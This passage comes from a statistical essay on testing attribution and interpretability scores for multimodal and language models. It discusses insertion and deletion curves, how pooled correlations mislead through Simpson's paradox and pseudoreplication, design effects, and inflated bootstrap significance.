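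Chen and colleagues report larger gains for EAGLE. On captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its insertion area was 0.701, against 0.561 for the better of two existing methods, and its deletion area 0.460, against 0.507. On visual questions, the insertion areas were 0.782 and 0.751, and the deletion areas 0.700 and 0.721. The researchers attribute the smaller margins there to answers that depend more on reasoning and language habits than on the picture.

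However, EAGLE's search optimises almost the same quantities that the test measures, so its success shows that a better order exists but is not independent evidence that the scores are right. *Learn to Rank* (2026), a vision-only study, goes further and trains an attribution method directly on the insertion and deletion measures. EAGLE is also slow. It needs 2,080 evaluations with 64 regions, and it took about 436 seconds per caption, compared with 22 and 63 seconds for the other methods.

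Differences between methods show up best at the start of the curve, before every method has removed the main object. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) plots full curves but also reports separate results for removing 10%, 20% and 30% of the image, because larger masks produce unnatural pictures whose effects can outweigh those of the highlighted regions. On Qwen2-VL-2B, removing the 10% that its method ranked highest lowered the log-probability of the target word by 1.205, 28% more than the next-best method. At 30%, the drop was 2.403 and the lead fell to 10%. *Saliency-R1* (2026) reports a similar pattern on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where the lead on image captions fell from 5.46% with 5% of the pixels removed to 2.57% with 30% removed.

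### What an average curve hides

A good average curve is evidence that the regions a method ranks highest, taken together, affect the model's output in a typical image. It is much weaker evidence about any single feature. When the probability drops after several regions are removed, the drop may come from their combination. Regions also differ from one image to the next, so averaging the curves doesn't measure the effect of a feature such as "leash" or "surgical ink".

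Serious errors about a rare feature can have little effect on an average. In the first dog example, moving the head from first place to last would raise the deletion area from 0.30 to 0.60. If a method made this mistake in 5% of images and ranked everything correctly in the others, its average would rise by only 0.015, less than half of VTRACE's lead on MMStar. An auditor looking for a rare shortcut, such as a laterality marker, could choose the wrong method by relying on such averages.

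The curves can also hide the direction of an effect. Some regions lower the probability of the answer. Chen and colleagues note that the probability can rise and then fall as regions are added back, and *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) describes an insertion curve that rises above the model's score for the full input. Yuan and colleagues force their curves to move in one direction by replacing each deletion value with the lowest value so far. If removing a region makes the response more likely, their curve stays flat, as if the region had no effect. They also rank tokens by the absolute value of the score, so the test cannot check its sign.

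Comparing scores with single-region effects would fill some of these gaps, but Yuan and colleagues report this comparison for only four images. They blurred one patch at a time and calculated the share of total measured importance in the 20% of patches with the highest scores. VTRACE's share was 0.50 on one image and 0.42 on another, compared with 0.46 and 0.35 for the strongest alternatives. Choosing patches at random would give about 0.20. VTRACE tied with another method on the third image and was slightly behind on the fourth.

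### The studies side by side

The table compares the main tests on multimodal models. The numbers of points for the two robot models are inferred from their p-values.

| Study | Feature | Intervention | Agreement measure | Unit of analysis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janizek and colleagues | Visual concept | Comparing balanced groups of images | One Pearson correlation | One feature in one fine-tuned model (800 points) | 0.53 |
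| Sun and colleagues | Landmark in a camera image | Painting over the landmark | Spearman correlation for each model and setting | One image with one landmark | Median 0.047 |
| Wulff and Cangelosi, GR00T | Layer | Restoring the layer's activation | One Pearson and one Spearman correlation | One layer under one corruption (98 points) | 0.946 and 0.972 |
| Wulff and Cangelosi, π0.5 | Layer | Restoring the layer's activation | One Pearson and one Spearman correlation | One layer under one corruption (63 points) | 0.089 and 0.097 |
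| Zheng and colleagues | Image token | Setting the token to zero | Mean of the Spearman correlations for each question | One token within one question (200 questions) | 0.25 for attention, 0.67 for the best quick score |
| Yuan and colleagues | Image token | Blurring patches in groups | Mean insertion and deletion areas | One image and response | 0.600 and 0.352 on MMStar |
| Chen and colleagues | Image region | Removing and restoring regions | Mean insertion and deletion areas | One image and response | 0.701 and 0.460 on captions |

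The areas have no fixed relation to the correlations, and the correlations measure different things. An auditor can't infer from GR00T's 0.946 whether the scores rank the layers correctly under any one corruption, because the points also differ in the type of corruption. In the token study, each correlation compares tokens from a single image, so differences between images cannot inflate it. Its 0.67, though lower, is therefore a more direct measure of how well the scores identify which parts of an image matter.

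## What pooling conditions and seeds does to a correlation

A pooled correlation is calculated over all the points together, regardless of which feature, training condition or model each came from. GR00T's 0.946 and VCR's 0.53 are both pooled correlations. Such a correlation reflects differences both between and within groups, and algebra shows how much each contributes.

### Splitting the correlation

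Suppose every point has a score x and an effect y, and the points fall into groups, such as one group per feature. A point's distance from the overall average is the sum of two distances:

x − x̄ = (x̄g − x̄) + (x − x̄g)

Here x̄g is the average of the point's own group, and the same split works for y. The covariance is the average of (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) over all points. When the two splits are multiplied out, the mixed products cancel, because distances from a group's own average add up to zero within that group. That leaves

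total covariance = covariance of the group averages + average covariance within groups

where larger groups count for more. Let ηx² be the share of the variance in scores that lies between groups, and ηy² the same share for effects. Dividing the equation by the two overall standard deviations gives

r = ηx·ηy·r(between) + √(1 − ηx²)·√(1 − ηy²)·r(within)

The between-group correlation, r(between), is the correlation of the group averages. The within-group correlation, r(within), is the correlation of the points after subtracting their group averages.

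Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, published this relation solved for r(between). Robinson described r(within) as the average of the groups' separate correlations, weighted by group size. This description is exact only if each variable has the same variance in every group.

Robinson warned sociologists against using regional statistics to draw conclusions about individuals. In the 1930 US census, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 across individuals but 0.946 across the percentages for nine regions. It was 0.773 across the 48 states, so the result also depended on how people were grouped. The correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate changed sign, from 0.118 across individuals to −0.619 across regions. About 9.9% of foreign-born people were illiterate, against 3.1% of those born in the country, but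 regions with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy.

### A pooled correlation of 0.5 from group averages alone

The invented data below cover two features, each measured in four models. Every cell gives the score and then the effect, in arbitrary units.

| Feature | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Striped | 2, 2 | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |

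Within either feature, the score does not predict the effect, so r(within) is 0. Red, for example, has an average effect of 1 both in the models where its score is 0 and in those where its score is 2. The two features' averages lie on a rising line, so r(between) is 1. Half the variance of each variable lies between the features, so the pooled correlation is √0.5 × √0.5 × 1 + √0.5 × √0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

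Someone who saw only the 0.5 correlation might use the score to choose the model that relies least on red, but they would do no better than choosing at random.

A well-documented case comes from machine translation, a language-only field, where researchers test automatic quality metrics by correlating their scores with human ratings. In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) trained a metric that takes the source text as input but not the translation. It gives every translation of a passage the same score, so its scores cannot separate good translations of that passage from bad ones. The table compares it with COMET, an established metric that does use the translation, on English-to-German data from a 2023 competition. For the lower two rows, the researchers computed a correlation within each group and averaged the results.

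| Translations compared | Source-only metric | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.469 | 0.432 |
| From the same translation system | 0.502 | 0.363 |
| Of the same passage | 0.000 | 0.508 |

The useless metric has the higher pooled correlation. Some passages are harder to translate than others, and a metric can reflect signs of difficulty, such as length, without using the translations at all. This metric's scores vary only between passages, so ηx is 1, the within-group part is zero, and the whole 0.469 is ηy × r(between).

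Grouping by translation system didn't help because each system translated many passages, so every group still contained the differences in difficulty. Researchers have to group by whatever produces the unwanted variation. In VCR's data, for instance, computing a separate correlation for each replicate number would not remove the differences between features and training conditions.

The following year's competition had the same weakness. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports a pooled correlation of 0.262 for a source-only metric on the English-to-German data, which placed the metric 13th of 26.

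### When the sign reverses

Suppose that across three models, red has scores of 1, 2 and 3 and effects of 4, 5 and 6, while striped has scores of 4, 5 and 6 and effects of 1, 2 and 3. Within each feature the correlation is 1. But striped has the higher scores and the lower effects, so r(between) is −1. About 77% of the variance lies between the features, and the pooled correlation is 0.23 − 0.77 = −0.54.

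This could happen to a concept-based score if the vector for "striped" also represented something that raises "positive" in every model. The scores for "striped" would then all be too high, even though they still rose and fell with the concept's effects.

*Beyond Popular Science* (Silver, 2026) gives correlations of +0.8 and +0.7 in two groups and −0.3 overall. If the groups have the same size and variances, the formula produces that overall correlation when 60% of the variance in each variable is between the groups: 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 = −0.3.

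Statisticians call such reversals Simpson's paradox. According to Silver, Colin Blyth coined the name in 1972, and Udny Yule had described similar reversals in 1903. Simpson's 1951 paper, *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables*, works through a milder case, in which an association disappears instead of reversing.

Simpson's invented example has 52 patients. Among the males, 8 of 13 treated patients survive (62%), against 4 of 7 untreated ones (57%). Among the females, 12 of 27 treated patients survive (44%), against 2 of 5 untreated ones (40%). Treated patients have better survival in both groups, but when the groups are combined, exactly half the patients survive with or without treatment. This happens because females have lower survival and make up a larger share of the treated patients than of the untreated ones. Simpson thought it would be absurd to reject the treatment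 as worthless when it benefits both sexes.

Earlier, the paper uses the same numbers to describe a pack of 52 cards, some of which a baby has dirtied. Among the dirty cards, and again among the clean ones, red cards are a little less likely than black ones to be court cards (kings, queens and knaves). In the whole pack there is no such difference. The combined table gives the sensible answer here, because the baby's choice of cards didn't affect how the pack was made up. The arithmetic is identical in both examples, so whether to pool depends on what the investigator wants to know.

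### When unequal scales hide a relation

Pooling can also make a good score look poor. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), which trains a fast predictor of ablation effects, relies on the fact that multiplying all the predictions by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change their Pearson correlation with the measured effects. This holds only if every point gets the same multiplier and constant. If the scores for red are shifted by one amount and the scores for striped by another, the pooled correlation changes.

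Features can have the same average effect but very different average scores. If 90% of the variance in scores and none of the variance in effects lies between features, the between-group part of the formula is zero and the pooled correlation is √0.1 × r(within). A perfect correlation within every feature would then give a pooled correlation of 0.32.

Differences in scale can lower the pooled correlation even when all the averages are zero. Suppose red's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and its effects a standard deviation of 5, and striped has the reverse. If the score follows the effect perfectly within each feature, the covariance is 5 for both. The average variance is (1 + 25)/2 = 13 for the scores and also for the effects, so the pooled correlation is 5/13 = 0.38. Robinson's description of r(within) doesn't hold here because the features have unequal variances. The average of the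 two separate correlations is 1, but r(within) is 0.38.

Translation metrics show differences of this kind in practice. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2024) reports that the metric XCOMET underestimated the system Lan-BridgeMT, whose translations people rated more highly than its XCOMET scores would imply for systems in general. Dilanni and Deutsch also simulated the problem by choosing a random amount for each passage and adding it to all the human ratings for that passage. Of the four agreement measures they compared, only pooled Pearson correlation got worse, although the order of the translations within each passage had not changed.

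VCR is prone to unequal scales because its formula leaves out how far each feature moves the activation. The CLIP-only baseline is less prone to this because it is a correlation, computed separately for each word and model, and always lies between −1 and 1. This may explain part of the baseline's slight lead over VCR in the synthetic experiment.

### What 0.53 averages over

VCR's pooled correlation avoids the inflation seen in translation because of how the models were trained. Janizek and colleagues gave every feature the same five training correlations, spaced evenly around zero. If the models learned positive and negative associations equally well, each feature's average effect was close to zero. Effects then varied almost entirely within features, so ηy was small, and differences between features' average scores could only lower the pooled correlation.

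The result still combines pairs on which VCR did well with pairs on which it failed. Suppose the six successful pairs each had a correlation of 0.7 and the two position pairs had 0, with equal variances and averages of zero throughout. The pooled correlation would be (6 × 0.7 + 2 × 0)/8 = 0.525, very close to the reported 0.53, even though no pair has a correlation near that value. The 0.7 and 0 are illustrative round numbers. The exact value for each pair is in one of the paper's charts, and the text gives only the information that six were above 0.6 and two were not significantly positive.

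Quite different patterns fit that description equally well. The table gives four invented examples. Unless noted otherwise, the scores and effects have the same spread in all eight pairs.

| Correlation in the six successful pairs | The two position pairs | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Correlation of 0 | 0.525 |
| 0.80 | Correlation of −0.30 | 0.525 |
| 0.61 | Effects of zero in every model | 0.528 |
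| 0.93 | Correlation of 0, scores spread twice as widely | 0.527 |

In the third row, the models never learned to use position, so VCR had no position effect to detect, and its performance on the other features is mediocre. In the fourth row, VCR is excellent for colours and shapes but produces large, meaningless scores for position. An auditor with a list of top concepts would have good reason to trust it in the first case, but to strike out every spatial word in the second. They couldn't tell from the pooled correlation which case they were in.

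Counting comparisons gives another view of the same problem. Dilanni and Deutsch prove that the Pearson correlation of a set of points equals the correlation of all the differences between pairs of points. VCR's 800 points form 319,600 pairs. Only 19,600 of them, or 6%, compare a feature with itself in two models. The other 94% compare different features, such as red in one model with "top" in another. (The pairs don't count equally, since large differences have more influence on the result.)

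### The experimenter sets the spread

Suppose a score equals the true effect plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the effects have a standard deviation of s, the correlation is

r = s / √(s² + 1)

This gives a correlation of 0.45 for a spread of 0.5, 0.71 for a spread of 1 and 0.89 for a spread of 2. Only the range of models or features differs between the three cases. The score is equally accurate in each, since it is off by the same amount on average and rises by one unit when the effect rises by one unit.

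In the synthetic experiment, the researchers largely determined that range by setting the training correlations to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. If each effect is proportional to the training correlation and the noise in the scores is the same in every condition, a correlation of 0.53 over the five settings implies noise with a standard deviation of about 1.13, on a scale where the training correlations have a standard deviation of 0.71. With the same noise, the correlation would have been 0.66 if the experiment had used only −1 and +1, and 0.34 if it had used only −0.5, 0 and 0.5.

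The wide range was a sensible choice, but the correlation of 0.53 describes VCR on this set of models. It can't be used to predict how well the scores would match the effects in a hospital's own model, where the concepts might all have modest effects. Comparing two scores is safer if both were tested on the same models, because the spread of the effects is then the same for both.

Machine translation researchers have seen this effect too. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) discusses competition results in which the best metrics reached correlations of up to 0.9 with human ratings across a large set of translation systems. Among the four best systems, some of the correlations were negative. A few very bad systems can produce a high correlation by themselves, since almost any metric will rank them last. Developers usually want to choose between good systems, and the metrics were much less reliable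 for that.

### Testing only the top of the list

Intervening on every feature takes a lot of compute, so researchers often test only those with the highest scores. This narrows the range of scores and usually lowers the correlation.

If the scores and effects of a large set of features follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.70, the same score can produce different correlations depending on which features a researcher tests. Testing only the tenth with the highest scores would give an expected correlation of about 0.37, while testing only the highest and lowest tenths together would give about 0.87.

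Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, made a selection of this kind in a language-only model. They used gradients to estimate how strongly one internal feature affects another, and built graphs whose edges are weighted by these estimates. To check the estimates, they pushed the activations along the first feature's direction and measured the change in the second. They did this for the 40 highest-weighted edges in each graph, over 300 conversations and three ways of defining the features, for a total of 36,000 interventions. Their graph of one 14-turn conversation had 10.4 million edges before pruning.

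The estimates agreed substantially with the measured effects. The researchers tested only the top edges, so agreement over all edges could well be higher. The estimates also had the correct sign for nearly 100% of the tested edges, and for at least 95% in every graph. But strong edges are the least likely to have the wrong sign, so this success rate may be lower for the millions of weak ones.

The correlations also fell as conversations got longer. Der and colleagues attribute this to complex effects that a gradient misses, which is plausible. Selecting only 40 edges may also contribute, because they are a smaller and more extreme part of a larger graph.

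An auditor who checks only the concepts at the top of a VCR list is in a similar position. A score can separate important concepts from unimportant ones very well and still show only a weak correlation among the top ten. Finding that all ten have real effects is little evidence that the method ranked them correctly.

### Following training and telling models apart

Simpson's trick of changing the labels also works on the invented table of red and striped features. Suppose all eight points describe red, with the top row showing four models whose training data linked red weakly with "positive" and the bottom row showing four whose data linked it strongly. The numbers and the pooled correlation of 0.5 stay the same, but the correlation is no longer misleading in the way it was, because the stronger link in the training data raised red's effect and the score rose with it.

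It is useful to know whether a feature's score changes when training changes the model's dependence on that feature. A developer who removes ink marks from training photographs, for example, will want to see the score for ink fall. A test for this purpose should measure the differences between training conditions, so removing those differences would remove the evidence.

Users may also want to know whether a score can distinguish models trained under the same condition. For example, a hospital might train ten models on the same photographs with different seeds and want to use the one that relies least on ink. The score in the relabelled table would not help, because within each row it is unrelated to the effect.

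VCR's 800 points could answer both questions, but the pooled correlation answers neither separately. The 16 features and five training correlations make 80 groups of ten replicates. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the variance in effects and 50% of the variance in scores lies between these groups. The formula becomes

r = 0.63 × r(between) + 0.32 × r(within)

A pooled correlation of 0.53 could come from a between-group correlation of 0.84 and a within-group correlation of zero, or from correlations of 0.70 and 0.28 respectively. In the first case VCR tracks training well but is no use for choosing among replicates, while in the second it tracks training somewhat less well but is of some use for choosing among them. Janizek and colleagues recorded the scores and effects needed to distinguish the two cases.

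A low correlation within conditions would not prove that the score is bad, because replicates of the same condition may differ very little in how much they rely on a feature. With noise of 1 and a spread of 0.2 among the replicates, the accurate score from the earlier example would have a correlation of only 0.20. Judging the score fairly therefore requires knowing the spread of the effects within each condition as well as the correlation.

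An auditor using VCR as its name suggests would rank the concepts in a single model, which is not quite the same as either of these questions. The synthetic experiment provides little evidence about such rankings. Each model contributes only two measured features, so just 400 of the 319,600 pairs of points compare features of the same model. These comparisons are also easy, because in four of the five conditions the two features had opposite links with the label.

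Perrella and colleagues accept, however, that only a pooled correlation tests whether a translation metric measures quality in absolute terms, whatever the passage. For VCR, such a test would matter to an auditor who wants one threshold for all concepts and models and investigates any score above it. That threshold makes sense only if a score of 0.2 means roughly the same for stripes as for red. Unequal scales make pooling an unfair test of the ranking within a feature, but for this auditor they are a real defect of the score.

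### Separate correlations for each response

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, a recent study of two language-only models, reports correlations within groups. The researchers gave the models descriptions of ethical conflicts, with or without a suggestion that the person telling the story was in the wrong. They trained a small network to edit a model's activations at each token so that the model's predictions under one prompt would match those under the other. They used Integrated Gradients to score each edit's contribution to the match, then measured the edit's effect by removing it and recording how much worse the match became.

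They tested ten edits in each response, the five with the largest scores and five chosen at random, and computed a Spearman correlation for those ten. The median over responses was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. As a control, they used the size of the edit in place of its score, which gave 0.36 and 0.53.

The same figure has scatter plots that combine edits from different responses. An upward trend in these plots could appear just because both scores and effects are larger in some responses than in others. The medians don't have this problem, and neither did the averages over questions in the image-token study. A correlation over ten edits is unreliable, but the median of these correlations is much steadier.

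However, the choice of edits probably raised the correlations, because including the five largest scores spreads the scores much more widely than ten random edits would. If scores and effects followed a joint normal distribution with a Pearson correlation of 0.70, a sample drawn half at random and half from the tenth with the largest absolute scores would have a correlation of about 0.85.

The control went through the same selection, so the gap between 0.58 and 0.36 is better evidence for the scores than the 0.58 alone. Even that gap may be somewhat too large, because the researchers picked the top five edits by score rather than size, which widened the spread of the scores more than that of the control.

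## How many independent observations a pooled sample holds

Pooling can also make a correlation look more certain than it is. The standard p-value is correct only if the points are independent, meaning that a chance error in one is unrelated to the errors in the others. If ten points share a source, a single chance error can affect all ten, and the test treats it as ten independent errors.

### Leaf bags and rats

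Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, called this mistake pseudoreplication. In one example, a researcher tests whether maple leaves rot at different speeds at depths of 1 and 10 metres in a lake by placing eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth, and finds a significant difference. The two spots may differ, but two spots at the same depth might differ just as much. All eight bags at a depth measure the same spot, so the researcher has only one independent observation per depth. Hurlbert found pseudoreplication in 27% of 176 ecological experiments, and in 48% of those that used significance tests.

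Eight bags in one place are a good way to learn about that place, but it is a mistake to use a statistical test on them to draw a conclusion about the whole depth.

*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) shows how large the error can be by simulating ten measurements on each of two rats from a population with a true average of 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives an average significantly below 50 (p = 2.7 × 10⁻⁷) and a 95% confidence interval of 32.9 to 40.2, which misses the true value. Using one average per rat gives p = 0.287 and an interval from −46.3 to 119.4. That interval is almost useless because two rats reveal so little about a population. Measuring each rat a hundred times would narrow the first interval further without adding any rats to the sample.

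Lazic also checked one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*. Of the 17 papers that used significance tests, only three gave enough detail to check for pseudoreplication, and two of those three appeared to have it. Lazic suspected it in five of the other 14.

Schank and Koehnle, in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem*, complain that pseudoreplication became a highly influential doctrine for judging manuscripts even though the concept had received very little critical analysis. A reviewer who rejects every study with repeated measurements would throw away good data. But the arithmetic in the example of the two rats is the same whether or not we call the problem pseudoreplication, and a researcher can calculate how much information repeated measurements add.

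### From 800 points to eight pairs

*What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) distinguishes the unit a claim is about, the unit assigned to a treatment, and the unit measured. In VCR's synthetic experiment, the claim is about visual features, the researchers assigned training correlations to sets of pictures, and they measured each feature in each fine-tuned model. The figure of 800 points is the number of measurements, not of features or picture sets.

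The 800 points share sources at several levels. They come from 400 models, and each model's two points come from the same activations, gradients and outputs. The two points are not independent, even though they usually have opposite signs. If red has a score of +0.2 and an effect of +0.4 in some model, while green has −0.2 and −0.4, each point adds 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 to the sum that determines the correlation, so green repeats red's contribution.

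Janizek and colleagues also drew the bootstrap samples for all ten models in each condition from a single training set. A bootstrap sample of 400 pictures contains about 253 different ones on average, and two such samples share about 160. If the red rectangles in the original set happened to be larger than the green ones, all ten models would probably learn from that chance difference. Lazic and colleagues describe the same problem with mice that share a water bottle, where one mistake in the dose affects the whole cage. The program that draws the shapes could have produced a new training set for every replicate, but the study used 40 in total.

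The ten models also share their test pictures, and the 40 training sets cover only eight pairs of features.

The table shows how the choice of unit changes the statistics. It uses a correlation of 0.53 throughout for illustration, although averaging the points within each unit would change the correlation. The intervals use Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For n = 40, z is 0.590 and its standard error is 0.164, so the limits for z are 0.268 and 0.912. Converted back, the limits for the correlation are 0.26 and 0.72.

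| Unit | n | p-value | 95% interval | Claim the count suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature in one model | 800 | 4 × 10⁻⁵⁹ | 0.48 to 0.58 | None beyond these points |
| Fine-tuned model | 400 | 2 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0.46 to 0.60 | New bootstrap replicates of the same training sets |
| Pair and training correlation | 40 | 0.0004 | 0.26 to 0.72 | New training sets for the same eight pairs |
| Feature pair | 8 | 0.18 | −0.28 to 0.90 | Features that nobody has tested |

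Janizek and colleagues report a p-value of 4.9 × 10⁻⁴⁹, which does not match a correlation of 0.53 with 800 points. Rounding does not explain the gap, since even 0.525, the lowest correlation that rounds to 0.53, would give about 7 × 10⁻⁵⁸. The discrepancy makes no practical difference because both p-values are far below any conventional significance threshold.

The count of 400 is appropriate only for claims about what another round of resampling from the same training sets would produce. Once those sets are fixed, the bootstrap samples are independent draws from them. Even for these claims, the standard formula is only a rough guide, because it treats the planned differences between training correlations as random variation.

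With 40 units, the correlation is still clearly above zero. This supports the claim that VCR would follow the effects of these same features if the researchers drew new pictures and trained again, but it provides little evidence about other features. OpenCLIP's trouble with "left" would affect all five training correlations for that pair, so those five results are not separate tests of whether VCR can handle position.

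An auditor who wants to use VCR on "ulcer" or "ruler" needs it to work on features outside the experiment. Lazic and colleagues explain that a researcher cannot find out whether outbred mice are smarter than inbred mice by testing one strain of each, however many mice are used, because any two strains may differ for other reasons. Similarly, the number of feature pairs matters most for this auditor, and a correlation of 0.53 from eight points could easily arise by chance.

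The p-value of 0.18 is not evidence that VCR fails, though. Six of the eight pairs had correlations above 0.6, and using a single row per pair would discard that information. The researchers also chose the pairs by hand rather than sampling visual features at random, and the overall result would probably have been worse with four position pairs instead of two. Predicting how well the result carries over to medical images therefore requires some judgement about how similar their features are to coloured rectangles and circles.

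For a claim about large multimodal models in general, the count is smaller still, since every model came from the OpenFlamingo family.

Sometimes a researcher is interested in the lower-level units themselves. *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication* (Lazic, Mellor and colleagues, 2020) mentions experiments that treat pregnant rodents to learn about their offspring. The hospital choosing among ten replicates of its own model is in a similar position, but its replicates still come from one training set.

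### The design effect

Points from the same group are rarely exact copies, so the effective number of independent observations usually lies between the number of groups and the number of points. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, the factor by which shared sources multiply the variance of an estimate.

The formula is easiest to derive for an average. Suppose each group has m points with variance σ², and any two points in a group have a correlation of ρ. The sum of the m points then has the variance

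mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the m points in a group were independent, their sum would have variance mσ². The design effect is the ratio of the actual variance to this value, which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of points by the design effect gives the effective sample size. The correlation ρ, called the intraclass correlation, equals the share of the total variance that lies between groups.

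In the example with two rats, Lazic reports a variance of 83.3 between the rats and 16.6 within them, so ρ = 83.3/99.9 = 0.83. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.83 = 8.5, so the 20 measurements are equivalent to about 2.4 independent ones.

A much weaker resemblance can also produce many false positives. Lazic cites a comparison of two groups of ten with an intraclass correlation of 0.30, for which a test at the 5% level gives a false positive 37% of the time. By the formula, the variance of each group's average is 1 + 9 × 0.30 = 3.7 times what it would be if the observations were independent. The test estimates that variance from the spread within groups, which reflects only 70% of the total variance, so t is √(3.7/0.70) = 2.3 times too large.

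For a slope, and therefore for a test of whether a correlation is zero, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1) × ρₓ × ρᵧ

where ρₓ is the intraclass correlation of the scores and ρᵧ that of the effects. (Strictly, ρᵧ applies to the part of the effects that the scores don't explain, but the two are the same if there is no relation.) The two correlations multiply because a chance slope comes from products of deviations in score and effect. Two points repeat the same accident only if they resemble each other in both. If replicates had nearly identical effects but unrelated scores, the design effect would be 1, and pooling them would not distort the test.

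Suppose differences between the 80 groups of ten replicates account for 50% of the variance in VCR's scores and 80% of the variance in its effects. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4.6, so the 800 points are equivalent to about 174 independent observations.

This calculation still treats the two features of each model as unrelated. If they are exact mirror images, their scores have a correlation of −1, and so do their effects. The product of these two correlations is +1, so each model's second point adds nothing and the effective sample size halves again, to 87. On these invented but reasonable figures, VCR's correlation of 0.53 is still highly significant, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁷. Its 95% interval is 0.36 to 0.67, about three times as wide as the interval for 800 points.

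However, the formula assumes that scores and effects have the same underlying relation in every group. That is doubtful here, since VCR worked for six pairs and failed for two. The uncertainty about a ninth pair comes mainly from this variation between pairs, which the design effect doesn't include.

### Significance that grows with computing time

VCR's test for individual concepts has a related fault. It compares the scores from B bootstrap samples of the test images with zero, using a one-sample t-test:

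t = mean score / (standard deviation / √B)

The standard deviation across the bootstrap samples is the standard error of the score. Dividing it by √B, where B is the number of samples, would be right only if each sample were a new set of images, but all the samples are drawn from the same few hundred. Drawing more samples makes the average for those images more precise but adds no information about other images.

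Suppose a concept's bootstrap scores have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4.

| Bootstrap samples | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Janizek and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of concepts, giving 5 × 10⁻⁶ for 10,000 concepts. The concept would fail the test with 25 samples and pass it with 100, even though the extra samples come only from more computation on the same images.

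This concept's score is only half a standard error from zero, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.6. If the bootstrap scores follow a normal distribution, 31% of them are negative. Janizek and colleagues say the test is meant to ensure that a concept's score keeps the same direction across samples, and this concept's score does not.

The Bonferroni correction is supposed to keep the chance of even one false positive among 10,000 concepts below 5%, but it can't compensate for the error. When the model has no true sensitivity to a concept, the concept's score differs from zero only because the auditor has a finite number of images. If such scores are normally distributed and the bootstrap estimates their standard error correctly, t is about √(B + 1) times too large. About 26% of these concepts would then pass the corrected threshold with 25 bootstrap samples, and about 63% would with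 100.

In the chest X-ray experiment, the researchers ran the same t-test over 25 random splits of 400 images into halves, instead of over bootstrap samples. Any two random halves share about half their images. For a simple average, the variance across random halves is (1 − ½) × σ²/200 = σ²/400, the same as the squared standard error for all 400 images. Dividing by √25 therefore makes the standard error about five times too small here as well.

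The fault affects which concepts an auditor may call significant, and the prediction about ink marks depended on that. It does not affect the order of the concepts, which depends on their mean scores. In the follow-up experiment with purple dots, the researchers used the bootstrap spread itself as the standard error, as they should have done for the concepts.

In a study of language-only models, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) report resampling without this error. They examined methods that look for a circuit, a small set of internal connections responsible for some behaviour. They made 100 bootstrap versions of each dataset, searched for the circuit in each one, and compared the results using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average over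 all models and tasks was 0.561. Two circuits of 20 connections with that score would share about 14. The researchers suggest 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. They treat the variation among the 100 results as the uncertainty, so using 1,000 bootstrap versions would measure it more precisely without making the circuits look more reliable.

They also measured how much the importance of a single connection in GPT-2 Small varies across inputs. The standard deviation was often close to half the mean for exact interventional effects, and often larger than the mean for gradient estimates. Each new independent input adds information, so the standard error of an average over N of them is the standard deviation divided by √N. To bring the standard error down to 10% of the mean, a researcher would need about 25 inputs if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 100 if it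 equals the mean.

Bootstrap samples may have made the circuits look somewhat less stable than they are. When Méloux and colleagues used new datasets of the same kind instead, the average overlap was higher, at 0.790. A bootstrap sample contains fewer distinct examples than the original dataset, which may explain part of the difference. VCR's replicates might also have resembled one another more if each model had trained on 400 distinct pictures.

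### A correlation of 0.98 from five models

Observations in a small sample can also share a source. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) studied multimodal models that produce a series of internal vectors, called latents, between seeing an image and answering a question. They trained five variants of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. For each variant, they fitted a linear probe to predict the correct answer from the model's internal state just before it answers. Across the five variants, probe accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with the variant's accuracy on V*Bench, a 191-question visual search test.

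| Variant | Probe accuracy (%) | V*Bench accuracy (%) | Change when noise is added (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.1 | 70.2 | −1.6 |
| Noise during training | 66.0 | 71.7 | −0.5 |
| Later training without latent targets | 64.9 | 69.6 | 0.0 |
| Two-stage latents | 50.2 | 57.1 | +2.1 |
| Three-stage latents | 48.7 | 57.1 | +2.6 |

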